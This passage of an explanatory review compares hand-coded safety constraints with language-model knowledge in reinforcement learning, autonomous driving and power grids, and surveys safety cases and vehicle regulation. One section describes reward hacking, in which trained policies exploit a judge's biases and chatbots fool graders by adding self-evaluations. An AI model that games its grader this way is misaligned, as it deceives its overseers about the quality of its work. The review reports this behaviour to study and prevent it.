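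There is little evidence that CLIP's signals warned of danger. A test in FormulaOne, a simulated race track, checked whether CLIP's scores rose in the 1 to 40 steps (up to 1.6 seconds) before a contact. It used AUC, the probability that a random moment shortly before a contact has a higher score than a random moment with no contact coming. Guessing gives 0.5. All 96 AUCs for CLIP's signals were between 0.149 and 0.497, so the scores were, if anything, lower before a contact. The number of steps since the start of the episode gave a better warning, with AUCs of 0.512 to 0.614. The test was not run in MetaDrive, where the improvement occurred.

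The method averages the danger score over whole episodes before it reaches the multiplier, so even a perfect score would have lost the information about when danger occurred. The score's effect was also tiny. Over 189 training runs, removing CLIP's term from the recorded updates changed the multiplier by at most 0.00036.

The bonus is therefore the likely source of the change on Hard. In sampled videos, the typical gate value there was between 0.90 and 0.98, so the gate varied little between situations. In one run examined in the paper, the bonus could add up to about 62 points over a full 1,000-step episode. A parked car could collect a similar amount without risking a collision. This may explain the passive episodes, but no experiment tested it.

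A low cost can also be misleading on the race track. In 1,000 test episodes, no policy completed the first of the route's seven stages. Across six methods, average cost had a correlation of 0.991 with the car's progress. Ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, went furthest and had by far the highest cost. Tetteh and Fleming therefore do not treat any cost differences on this track as evidence about safety.

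### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most direct control is to compare policies at the same speed or progress. Researchers could train the agent without a language model several times with different weights on speed, plot its collision rate against its speed, and see whether policies trained with a language model lie below that curve. Anvar and colleagues' results show that the curve would cover a wide range. Between 20,000 and 50,000 training steps, the speed score of the agent without a language model fell from 0.83 to 0.68 on "highway", and the share of its episodes without collisions rose from 63% to 89%. If a lower weight on speed brought its speed score to 0.26 with 99% of episodes free of collisions, changing that weight would have achieved the same result as adding Gemma3-12B.

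Researchers could give a second agent the language model's scores shuffled between situations, which would keep their average and spread but remove their connection with the road. If the car is still as safe, the content of the advice was not what helped. A further run with a constant score would show how much comes from survival bias. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) ran this kind of test on language-model agents trained with an extra text target. The correct text raised their score from 49.5% to 69.3%, and shuffled text raised it to 76.0%. In a related comparison in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), rewards from image-text models did worse than an exploration bonus unless the designers handled errors in the scores.

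Neither driving study tested scrambled advice, but Tetteh and Fleming came close by replacing CLIP's eight detailed sentences with one plain pair, "the car is driving safely" and "the car is in an unsafe situation". The catastrophe rate on Hard was 22.2% with the plain pair and 19.4% with the detailed sentences. The detail therefore contributed little, although the plain pair still carries some meaning.

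Ablations would show which part of a method matters by removing one component at a time. The comparison on Hard added the bonus, the gate and the multiplier term together, so it does not separate their effects. The rest of the algorithm also has to be the same on both sides. On the race track, the method with CLIP had a catastrophe rate of 8.0%, compared with 2.5% for a baseline with matching settings and 18.3% for one with different settings. Whether CLIP appeared to help or harm therefore depended on the baseline.

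A study would also need more training runs, roughly 50 per method, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 points, the gap that remained without the passive episodes. This estimate is based on the published variation in catastrophe rates between seeds on Hard, where the standard deviation was 12.2 points without CLIP and 8.9 with it. At about five hours each, the runs for both methods would take about 500 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 4,200 hours for all the training in the paper.

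Finally, the tests should use scenarios that the policy has not trained on, because a policy can do well on familiar roads by memorizing where the hazards are, without learning to recognize hazards in general. MetaDrive's test scenarios were meant to be new, but the software converted their numbers to ones from the training pool, so scenario 10,000 became scenario 0. Huang and colleagues did test their policy in new towns, but it completed so few trips there that its low speed at impact is weak evidence of safety.

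## How language-model knowledge differs from hand-coded constraints

If an engineer and a language model each write the braking rule gap ≥ v²/2b with b = 5 m/s², the two versions block the same actions in the car's software, fail on the same wet road and get the same result in every test. If the car instead sends the language model a description of the traffic and asks whether the gap is safe, the model may draw on the same physics, but its answer can change with the wording of the request, when the same request is repeated, or when its supplier releases a new version.

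For safety, the form a piece of knowledge takes matters more than who wrote it. A hand-coded constraint is a rule that a person writes as a formula or program. A language model can supply knowledge as frozen output, which it writes once, such as a rule or reward function, or as live judgement, which it gives by answering a new query about each situation. Frozen output shares most of the strengths and weaknesses of a hand-coded constraint.

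| Property | Hand-coded constraint | Frozen output | Live judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | An engineer, who can cite a manual or a measurement | Training text that users can't trace, but a draft they can keep | The same training text, and a new answer each time |
| Coverage | What engineers foresaw | What the model thought to include | Anything a prompt can describe |
| Consistency | Same input, same result | Same input, same result | Varies with wording, sampling and version |
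| Numerical precision | As good as the measurement | Exact, though the number may be a guess | Often coarse |
| Typical errors | Omissions, wrong constants, conflicts | The same, plus plausible misreadings | Scattered and hard to reproduce |
| Checking | Review, tests, sometimes proof | Review, tests, sometimes proof | Samples of its answers |
| Cost and delay | An engineer's time, once | A few queries and a review, once | A query for every situation |
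| Updating | Edit the rule | Edit or regenerate it, then check again | Edit the prompt, with uncertain effects |
| What a learner can exploit | Any gap in the rule | Any gap in the rule | Any consistent bias |

### Asking the same question twice

Most of the evidence on consistency comes from language models that judge text. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of chatbot answers to 50 prompts, ten times each. The inputs were identical, and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was zero. The model still gave inconsistent verdicts on 20% of the prompts, and the average rate of changed verdicts was 6.4%. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of individual outcomes changed on an identical rerun, although the test used two chatbots of nearly equal quality, which makes changes more likely.

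The Gemini test produced the same overall winner all ten times, which is good enough for ranking chatbots, but a car acts on single verdicts. Verdicts also change mostly in close cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a faster kind of model that returns a probability with each verdict, and every verdict that changed on its chemistry questions had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Close cases are where a safety limit is useful, such as when the gap is 39 or 41 m and the car needs 40 m to stop.

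Jev responded in about 0.2 seconds, much faster than a vision-language model, but at 20 m/s the car still travels 4 m in that time.

The same study shows how easily a live judgement becomes untraceable. It requested "jev-latest" in its main runs and did not record which version replied. A separate test that day recorded only one version, but without that test nobody would know which model produced the results. The choice of model matters more than rerunning the test. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, changing the judge moved the total by up to four points, while repeating the test moved it by 0.5 to 1.2.

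Storing the judgement as code removes this variation. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had a language model write its judging criteria as short Python programs instead of judging each answer. When answers contained features known to bias judges, the programs were about 16% more consistent than Qwen2.5-14B judging the answers directly. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) later used such programs to label training data for a reward model, which outperformed one trained on a commercial language model's preferences at a fiftieth of the query cost.

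*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) compared a much stronger live judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with programs that a leading model wrote to decide which documents were relevant to each search topic. The programs agreed with human assessors about as well as Sonnet did when it read every document itself. Writing them cost less than $0.50 per topic, however many documents there were. But relevance to a search is probably easier to express in code than the likelihood that a child will run into the road. The programs also haven't been tested on documents stuffed with keywords.

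The main advantage of frozen output is that people can reject it before anything depends on it. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, had DeepSeek-V3.1 write 33,728 planning tasks for robots as Python scripts, each with a precise condition for when an action is dangerous. Automatic checks rejected 46% of the scripts, even though the model could revise each one up to five times. Human reviewers applying strict criteria then rejected 32.6% of the rest, including 55.1% of those about social norms. Only 36% of the drafts survived, which is a poor record for the model, but the faulty drafts did no harm. Model fees came to about one cent per accepted task, not counting the reviewers' time.

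A review can also make up for a rule's unknown origin. If a language model proposes a braking figure of 5 m/s² without a traceable source, engineers can measure the car's braking and cite the measurement instead. They cannot do this when the model uses a figure in a live answer without stating it.

### When people write the rules and a model applies them

Some systems mix these forms, with people writing the rules in ordinary language and a model deciding whether each case satisfies them. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes an influential early version, which OpenAI used to train chatbots to respond safely. People wrote simple propositions, such as that a response criticizes the user's request in judgmental language, and rules that used these propositions to rank responses as ideal, less good or unacceptable. A second language model estimated the probability that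 each proposition was true of a response, and the system used these probabilities to compute a reward.

Anyone can read such a rule and see who wrote it, but its effect still depends on the model used as the grader. OpenAI's team called the choice of grader "highly impactful" and got more precise labels of forbidden content from a model trained only to be helpful.

Taking probabilities from the grader also avoids a problem with numerical precision. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) found that Llama 3 70B mostly returned 0, 0.5 or 1 when asked to score responses between 0 and 1. The paper instead asked the model whether a response followed the rule and subtracted the probability of "no" from that of "yes", which gives a finer scale. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) has its grader choose from a few whole-number levels, with worked examples and their correct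 grades in the prompt. This can make each level clearer, but the grade is still a judgement rather than a measurement. A grader with three levels cannot distinguish a gap of 39 m from one of 41 m, whereas the braking formula can.

Wording is another source of error. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave models a written safety policy and a record of what an AI agent had done, and asked whether the agent had acted safely. They then reworded the policy, for example by replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" or moving an exception to a separate section at the front. Three annotators confirmed that the meaning had not changed. Rewording the policy altered up to 9.1% more verdicts than repeating the question with the original policy. Moving an exception had the largest effect on three of the four main models.

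The models responded to the policy's content. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, for example by changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations", between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all in the expected direction. But the models also responded to changes that should have had no effect. In half of the cases drawn from the main dataset, human labels depended on how strict the standard was, compared with about 10% in the full dataset, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Even so, clear cases accounted for 18% to 43% of the changes.

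The four models were small, like those that automated systems use to save time and money. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model, did better, and rewording the question changed its verdicts no more often than repeating it did. Its verdicts still sometimes changed, and not only in hard cases, since 31% of the changes counted as unreasonable reversals. *JudgeSense* (2026), a broader test, found that 25 judges agreed less with their own earlier verdicts on all four tasks when the request was reworded.

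This sensitivity makes live rules harder to update than they appear, because adding a sentence to a prompt may also alter unrelated verdicts. *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications* (Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth, 2026) proposes keeping the rules in a structured database outside the policy. At each step, a shield computes the permitted actions from the current rules. If an operator adds a rule that a certain tool needs a supervisor's approval, the shield blocks the tool from the next step onwards, without retraining. The database also records the source of each edit. A language model may help people write an edit, but the shield enforces only the structured version.

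They have not tested their proposal experimentally, and they acknowledge two difficulties. A correct edit has no effect, or the wrong one, if its terms do not match the sensor data. An edit that removes many actions may leave the policy in situations where it performs badly until it is trained further. Updating a reward is slower still, whoever wrote it, because the policy has to be retrained.

### How a learner exploits mistakes

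A policy that trains against a live judge can also learn the judge's weaknesses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks the judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Random noise in a model's ratings largely averages out over thousands of training steps, but bias persists, and training favours whatever behaviour it causes to be overrated. For example, a vision-language model might rate a scene as slightly safer when a lorry fills the view, because no pedestrians are visible. An agent trained on those ratings may learn to follow lorries closely.

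Researchers have seen this happen with chatbots. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), earlier work found that models learned to fool the grader by adding long evaluations of their own answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) graded its models with both the training judge and a stronger one, and found that they were learning to satisfy the training judge without writing better responses. Leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step reduced the problem. Before training starts, *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates how a policy might exploit a list of criteria and repairs the list, which is possible because the criteria are already fixed.

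Hand-written rewards are just as open to exploitation as those from a language model. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle rode in circles, and the Tartu driving policy went around the stop line through the oncoming lane. But hand-written rewards are easier to repair. Sisask and colleagues could see that the stop line was too short, whereas a bias inside a neural network has no line of code to correct. A check that runs only in operation avoids both kinds of exploitation, because the policy never trains against it.

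### A heuristic and a language model on the same grid

Few studies compare language-model knowledge directly with an engineered alternative. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, published in March 2026, does so on two simulated power grids where the agent changes how lines connect. Its language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, is small by current standards.

The language model's role is to improve the agent's stored experience. Every 200 training steps, the system selects past actions that earned a low reward. It sends the model a description of each situation, including overloaded lines, abnormal voltages and examples of bad actions, and requests a better action. The simulator runs each suggestion, and the system stores the result next to the original experience, so the agent learns the real consequences even when a suggestion is bad. The system discards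 invalid suggestions, and the finished policy runs without the language model.

The physics heuristic plays the same role in the rival system. In an unsafe situation, it shortlists corrective actions based on line loads, simulates each one step ahead, and selects the one that best relieves the overload without causing a collapse. The table also shows the SAC algorithm without either source of help.

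| Grid and source of help | Steps with an overload | Steps with a voltage violation | Steps survived | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 buses, none | 2.486% | 7.073% | 518 | 16,430 |
| 36 buses, physics heuristic | 0.451% | 3.986% | 514 | 15,700 |
| 36 buses, language model | 0.817% | 1.441% | 1,028 | 30,880 |
| 118 buses, none | 1.033% | 4.341% | 92 | 110,180 |
| 118 buses, physics heuristic | 0.942% | 4.982% | 69 | 81,970 |
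| 118 buses, language model | 0.418% | 1.731% | 357 | 428,980 |

On the smaller grid, the heuristic led to fewer overloads and the language model to fewer voltage violations. The most likely reason is that the heuristic used only line loading, while the language model's prompt also listed every abnormal voltage. An engineer could add voltage to the heuristic, but the study did not test that, so it is unclear whether the gain came from the language model's knowledge or from the extra information.

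The language-model system also kept the smaller grid running twice as long. Both systems earned about 30 points per step, so the longer run gave it about twice the total reward.

The average survival of 1,028 steps is impossible if, as the paper says, the tests on this grid used episodes of 864 five-minute steps, or three days. At least some of the test episodes must have been longer. The paper's list of settings gives the maximum episode length as "864/2016", and 2,016 steps is a week. If all the test episodes were set to last a week, the grid ran for 51% of the available time and failed after about three and a half days on average. Other charts in the paper show it running for nearly all of every week, but they use data from the weeks in which the policy did best.

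There is a problem with the overall safety score too. The paper defines it as

safety cost = 0.9 × overload rate + 0.1 × voltage violation rate

For the heuristic on the smaller grid, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.451 + 0.1 × 3.986 ≈ 0.80, but the paper reports 0.522. The language model's reported cost of 0.880 matches the formula, so the heuristic's lead is much smaller than it looks. Five of the paper's ten safety costs are lower than the formula gives, and all five belong to rival methods. These mistakes make the paper's own method look worse by comparison.

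The heuristic was also a weak example of engineered knowledge, since it did not survive longer than unassisted SAC on either grid. The specialised agent in Dogoulis and Cordy's tests lasted about 60 hours on another grid with 118 substations, twice as long as the language-model system here. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes that agent as a combination of methods from earlier competitions and safety heuristics. The test conditions differed, so the two systems can't be ranked on these results, but a single simple heuristic clearly does not show the limit of what engineers can write down.

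On one graphics processor, adding the language model increased training time from about 5 to 35 hours and memory use from about 16 to 80 gigabytes. When the system queried the model much more often than once every 200 steps, learning became unstable and the grid failed sooner.

### Omissions, wrong constants and conflicting rules

The grid study also shows how hand-coded knowledge fails. Its heuristic ignores voltage in every situation. The Tartu team made the same kind of omission with a stop line that covered only one lane.

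Constants can be wrong in less visible ways than the braking figure on the wet road. The safety cost for the grid systems weights overloads at 0.9 and voltage violations at 0.1 in evaluation, but the reverse in training. Applying the training weights to the test results gives a cost of 3.63 for the heuristic and 1.38 for the language model, which reverses their order. The heuristic comes out safer only if overloads have more than about 87% of the weight. Which system counts as safer therefore depends on a hand-chosen weight, and the paper gives no reason for the choice.

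Another constant appears to switch off a safeguard altogether. The agent has a network that estimates the future safety cost of an action, always between 0 and 1, and it pays a penalty when the estimate exceeds a tolerance:

penalty = max(0, estimated cost − tolerance)

The paper sets the tolerance to 1, which the cost estimate can never exceed, so the penalty is always zero. Unless the code differs from the published description, the constraint has no direct effect on the policy. Adding this safety component to an earlier language-model method raised survival on the smaller grid from 619 to 684 steps, but that gain must have another cause. Learning to estimate cost may have improved a part of the network that the policy shares. A reader can find the error in a minute by checking the constant against the formula, but nobody corrected it before publication, so the option to inspect code makes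 it safer only if someone does the inspection.

Rules that are each sensible can also conflict. Suppose one rule requires the car to stop before an obstacle and another limits braking to 3 m/s² for the passengers' comfort. At 20 m/s and 50 m from the obstacle, the car needs to brake at 4 m/s² or more, so no action satisfies both. If both rules are written as formulas, a solver can find the conflict before the car drives. A language model that reads them as prose will probably give some answer anyway, perhaps a different one each time, and nobody may notice the conflict. Khandelwal and colleagues cite the difficulty of checking prose for consistency as one reason not to enforce it directly.

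### Dangers that nobody listed

Language models' broad knowledge should help most with dangers that are left unstated. A study by Zhang, Qu and colleagues, published in April 2026, tested whether the models use that knowledge. In one example, a robot has to put down a knife. The task description states that a child is near the table, but not that leaving the knife there is dangerous. Putting it in a drawer is safe. A program checks each plan against the hidden danger conditions, so the verdict does not depend on another language model.

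The team tested 23 models on 1,044 hard tasks. Gemini 3 Pro produced workable plans for all but 0.4% of them, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, did best, completing 81.0% of tasks safely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found workable plans for 93.0% of tasks, but its plans were both workable and safe for only 44.8% of tasks. The team chose these tasks because a panel of seven models had found them difficult, so models would probably do better on the rest of the benchmark. The team also tested the models without a shield to block dangerous actions.

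To separate planning skill from awareness of danger, Zhang and colleagues also checked whether each plan avoided danger regardless of whether it would work. Across the models, the safe completion rate was close to the product of the two abilities:

safe completion ≈ workable plans × plans that avoid danger

Larger models improved mainly at producing workable plans. The share of workable plans rose from 0.5% with the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama to 52.5% with the 405-billion-parameter version, but the share of plans that avoided danger rose only from 41.4% to 52.0%. The larger model completed more tasks safely mostly because more of its plans worked. Three commercial reasoning models reached 71% to 81% on avoiding danger. The team suspects that their training explains this, but the models' makers have published too few details to check.

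Adding between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to 50 of the tasks reduced safe completion by an average of 18.6 percentage points across seven models. GPT-5-mini still produced workable plans for nearly every task, but its safe completion fell by 22.9 points. In contrast, a hand-coded condition such as "no knife on a table near a child" gives the same result however many other objects are in the room.

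Language models often recognise a danger but fail to avoid it when planning. Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSafe*, asked nine models to judge single household actions and to plan long tasks in rooms averaging 12 hazards. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of the unsafe actions, although it also rejected 22.7% of the safe ones. It completed only 78.2% of the long tasks safely, and no other model exceeded 65%. If Gemini missed each of 12 hazards independently 0.8% of the time, about 91% of its plans would still be free of danger, so small recognition errors do not explain the whole gap. Some plans may have been safe but failed to reach the goal. Even so, the results favour asking a model to list the dangers in advance, having people remove the false alarms, and leaving enforcement to a program.

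### Larger and newer models

Many of the control experiments used small models, and none described so far used a leading model of late 2026, which limits what they can show about language models in general. Factors other than size also matter. Anvar and colleagues' two models were similar in size but produced very different driving, and the specially trained guard models in *EMBGuard* (2026), with only 2 and 4 billion parameters, matched GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at judging physical risks.

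Some of these weaknesses are gone in the strongest models, and others are smaller. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers varied no more when a prompt was reworded than when the same prompt was repeated. But when translating nested rules into temporal logic, even Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra got about a quarter of them wrong.

Leading models also differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, measures this as the share of questions not answered correctly for which the model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or an admission that it did not know. The rate is 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. In September, before a revision of the test's questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly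 would give wrong answers to about 15% of all questions at a rate of 51%, and to about 1% at a rate of 4%. For a safety rule, an admitted gap is far better than a guess, because engineers can look up the missing number.

GPT-5.6 Sol's answers therefore held up well under rewording, but the model was very likely to guess, so an engineer cannot judge a model's reliability from a single score. The drop from 92% to 51% also came with a single change of version. That update would have changed the behaviour of a system that relies on live judgement, probably for the better, but the system's earlier test results would no longer have applied. A rule written by the older model would have stayed the same, including any unchecked numbers the model had guessed.

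## What can be shown before a system is deployed

Before a self-driving car goes on the road, its maker has to convince people outside the company that it is safe enough, which takes more than a policy's weights or a single test score. The maker usually presents a safety case, which consists of a claim that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, the evidence, and the argument that connects the two. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls this the most widely used way to decide whether an autonomous system is safe enough. Engineers divide the main claim into smaller claims about each component, until a test, a measurement or a proof can support each one.

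### A safety case for the braking car

One claim might be that a car driving at up to 20 m/s on dry or wet roads will not hit a stationary obstacle in its lane. If the car has a shield, the argument might run as follows. The car detects every obstacle from at least 62 m away and measures the gap to within 2 m. It can always brake at 4 m/s² or more, so it needs at most 50 m to stop. It travels at most 10 m if it holds its speed for one 0.5 s decision. These distances and the 2 m measurement error add up to 62 m, so the shield lets the car hold its speed only if the measured gap is at least 62 m, and otherwise makes it brake.

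Each step needs its own kind of evidence. Engineers can measure braking on a wet track, compare the sensors with surveyed distances, and prove that the shield's code follows the rule. The argument does not depend on the learned policy. Detection is the weakest step because it usually relies on a neural network, and nobody can prove that the network will recognise every obstacle. If the network first detects a stopped lorry at 45 m on a wet road, the car still hits the lorry at about 6 m/s even though the shield brakes fully.

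The other views would rest the same claim on different arguments.

| Approach | Main argument | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided learning | A tested fallback takes over when the estimated risk is too high | Tests of the fallback and of the assumed range of models | The theorem may limit only average cost |
| Learning at scale | The finished policy rarely fails | Real and simulated trips, and a comparison between them | Whatever the simulator leaves out |
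| Language model, frozen output | People have reviewed the rule, or tested the policy trained on the reward | Code review, measurements, policy tests | Dangers that neither the model nor the reviewers thought of |
| Language model, live judgement | Its answers are right often enough and arrive in time | Sampled answers and delays from one fixed version | Situations unlike the samples |
| Language model proposes, formal check decides | The check rejects every unsafe proposal | Proof of the check, human review of each rule | Valid rules with the wrong meaning |

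Reward shaping provides almost no direct evidence of safety, since a theorem about which policy is best does not show that the trained policy is safe. If a policy keeps learning after deployment, it is no longer the one the assessors examined, so its safety case has to rest on whatever limits the changes, such as SOOPER's check on expected cost.

Advocates of scale have the hardest claim to prove, since they need more failure-free trips as the permitted failure rate falls. But their evidence covers the whole task, while the argument for the shield covers stationary obstacles and not cyclists, junctions or cars that cut in. A maker would probably combine the two, using a proof for the few dangers that engineers can write down and test results for the rest.

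### What the rules for cars require

Three published standards deal with this kind of argument, though none is law in itself. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but cannot detect a pedestrian against the sun. Developers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger such failures and work to reduce both the known dangerous scenarios and the unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies safety engineering to the AI components of road vehicles, including their training data. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster and with less agreement than a full standard. UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, lists what a safety case for an autonomous product should address but does not set a pass mark for driving.

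*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The regulations are binding. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their test tools are credible, and demonstrate that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. Vehicles must record safety data, and manufacturers must monitor and report on how they perform after release.

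The same requirements exist in two versions because they belong to two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, they are UN Regulation No. 185, and one member country's approval is valid in the others, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country in that agreement starts its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and can decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

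As of December 2026, Regulation 185 had been adopted but was not yet in force. The secretary of the responsible working party told reporters it would enter into force in January 2027, though UN News had expected this to take about a month. The guidance on how to interpret the rules is still a draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from a site that tracks these negotiations, gives March 2027 as a possible adoption date.

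The regulations rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with a pass mark, as Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, notes that the January draft had no single performance threshold.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes several of the regulation's relevant paragraphs. The manufacturer has to explain how it found its test scenarios, including normal driving, critical situations and faults. It also has to state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" by which it judges that the tests cover the conditions the car is meant for. Assessors then look at simulation, track and road tests together. The quoted paragraphs don't rule out distance driven as evidence, although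 Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, concludes that it no longer counts. But three million trips without incident on the same dry roads would be a poor case under these rules. For the braking car, the tests would have to include wet roads, and ice too if the car is allowed to drive on it.

Manufacturers choose their own metric and target, and an authority decides whether these are good enough, so two authorities could disagree about what is "reasonable" until the guidance settles. Britain has also pointed out, in one of the papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), that the regulation has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements.

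Monitoring after deployment will show whether the safety case was right. In another of these papers, the European Commission tested metrics that warn of a crash on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, against 0.832 for time to collision. A regulator could track such a metric across a fleet without waiting for injuries.

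### End-to-end systems and older rules

None of the paragraphs Foretellix quotes requires a hand-written check while the car is driving. An end-to-end system, in which one large network turns sensor data into driving commands, could in principle qualify on test evidence. Japan told the drafting group in October 2026 that such systems raise particular concerns because it is hard to see how they reach a decision, reproduce that decision, or find the cause of an accident. It proposed that the group identify the issues and discuss whether these systems need their own requirements before amending the text.

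Driver assistance, where a person must still supervise, falls under the more prescriptive Regulation 171. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), a set of slides from the Dutch approval authority, explains why an end-to-end system may not meet it. Engineers sometimes cannot make the network obey a specific numerical limit, and traditional tests assume that a car will behave the same way each time. European law allows an exemption for new technology if the manufacturer shows, with test results, that it provides at least the same level of safety as the rule it does not meet. The Dutch process includes an audit of the company, checks of its simulator, track tests and a "driving behaviour exam" on public roads. The first approval is valid in only one member state.

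A numerical limit is easy to meet if the software enforces it, but difficult to meet with a network that has only learned to stay near it. Rules based on a safety case allow either approach, but the difficulty is then in producing the evidence.

### Aviation has drafts for reinforcement learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is further from final rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, numbered NPA 2025-07. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, these cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems and hybrid systems will follow. In June 2026 EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI, which adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and opened it to comment for ten weeks. The issue was still a proposal in September. A company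 that wants to put a learned controller with a hand-written safeguard into an airliner therefore has only draft guidance to work from.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) says applicants should state what the system is for and where it must not be used, and should test it in normal, abnormal and borderline conditions. They also have to document the data and the learning process, because the behaviour of a learned model "cannot be separated" from them. EASA also says that simply adding a human supervisor is not enough.

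The paper also states that an AI tool may not need to be qualified if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but does if people rely on that output without verification. For example, if a language model drafts the car's braking rule, the model's reliability hardly matters unless engineers skim the draft and accept it instead of deriving and measuring the rule again. The safety argument then depends on the model.

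### What driving developers disclose

In the early paper *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, used reinforcement learning only to choose what the car should aim for, such as a speed, a lane position and which cars to let pass. A planner with no learned parts then turned these aims into a path that respected hard limits.

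A year later the same three published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Its best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind, ρ its response time, a the most it might accelerate during that time, and b the braking it will then apply at the very least. The car in front travels at v_f and brakes at no more than b_f. The formula assumes the worst within these limits: the car in front brakes as hard as it can just as the car behind is speeding up.

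With ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 5 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs to be about 54 m from a stationary obstacle. The simple braking formula gives 40 m because it leaves out the response time. Behind another car at the same speed, it needs 14 m if that car can brake at 5 m/s², and 29 m if it can brake at 8 m/s². A car that gets closer than the minimum has to brake until the distance is safe again.

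RSS has further rules for sideways movement, right of way and hidden road users. If everyone obeys the rules, no collisions occur. A car that obeys them may still be hit if others don't, but it will not have caused the crash, which is similar to the idea of legal safety. The formula and its proof are public, so anyone can criticise them. To predict how closely a particular car will follow, you also need its values for ρ, a, b and b_f, which are all judgements about how cautious to be. The proof also assumes that the car perceives other road users correctly.

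Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, gives learning a larger role. Its post *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a large model that takes in sensor data and generates the car's trajectory, which a separate layer on the car then validates. The model also outputs objects and road layout in an explicit form that the layer can use for validation. The post describes roughly where the layer sits, but does not give the rules it applies or how often it rejects the model's trajectories.

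Nvidia relies more on end-to-end learning, but the driving software it announced for the Mercedes-Benz CLA in January 2026 also runs a conventional system, built from separately engineered parts, alongside the end-to-end network. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, explained that an evaluator lets the network drive when its confidence about the situation is high and otherwise hands over to the conventional system. This is close to Simplex, except that the switch in Simplex depends on a region from which the backup can provably recover, and Nvidia's announcement gave no such criterion. The product is also driver assistance, so a person is supposed to catch what both systems miss.

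Carmakers that buy such software may not know everything about it either. Britain has raised the idea of approving a driving system separately from the car, so that it need not be assessed again for every model. Its paper also lists drawbacks, including suppliers withholding information and uncertainty about who is legally responsible.

### Trials and routine service outside driving

In 2023 AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit and, according to DARPA, never had to take over during the dogfights. The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. That number of flights can rule out only very high failure rates, and each software change produced a somewhat different system.

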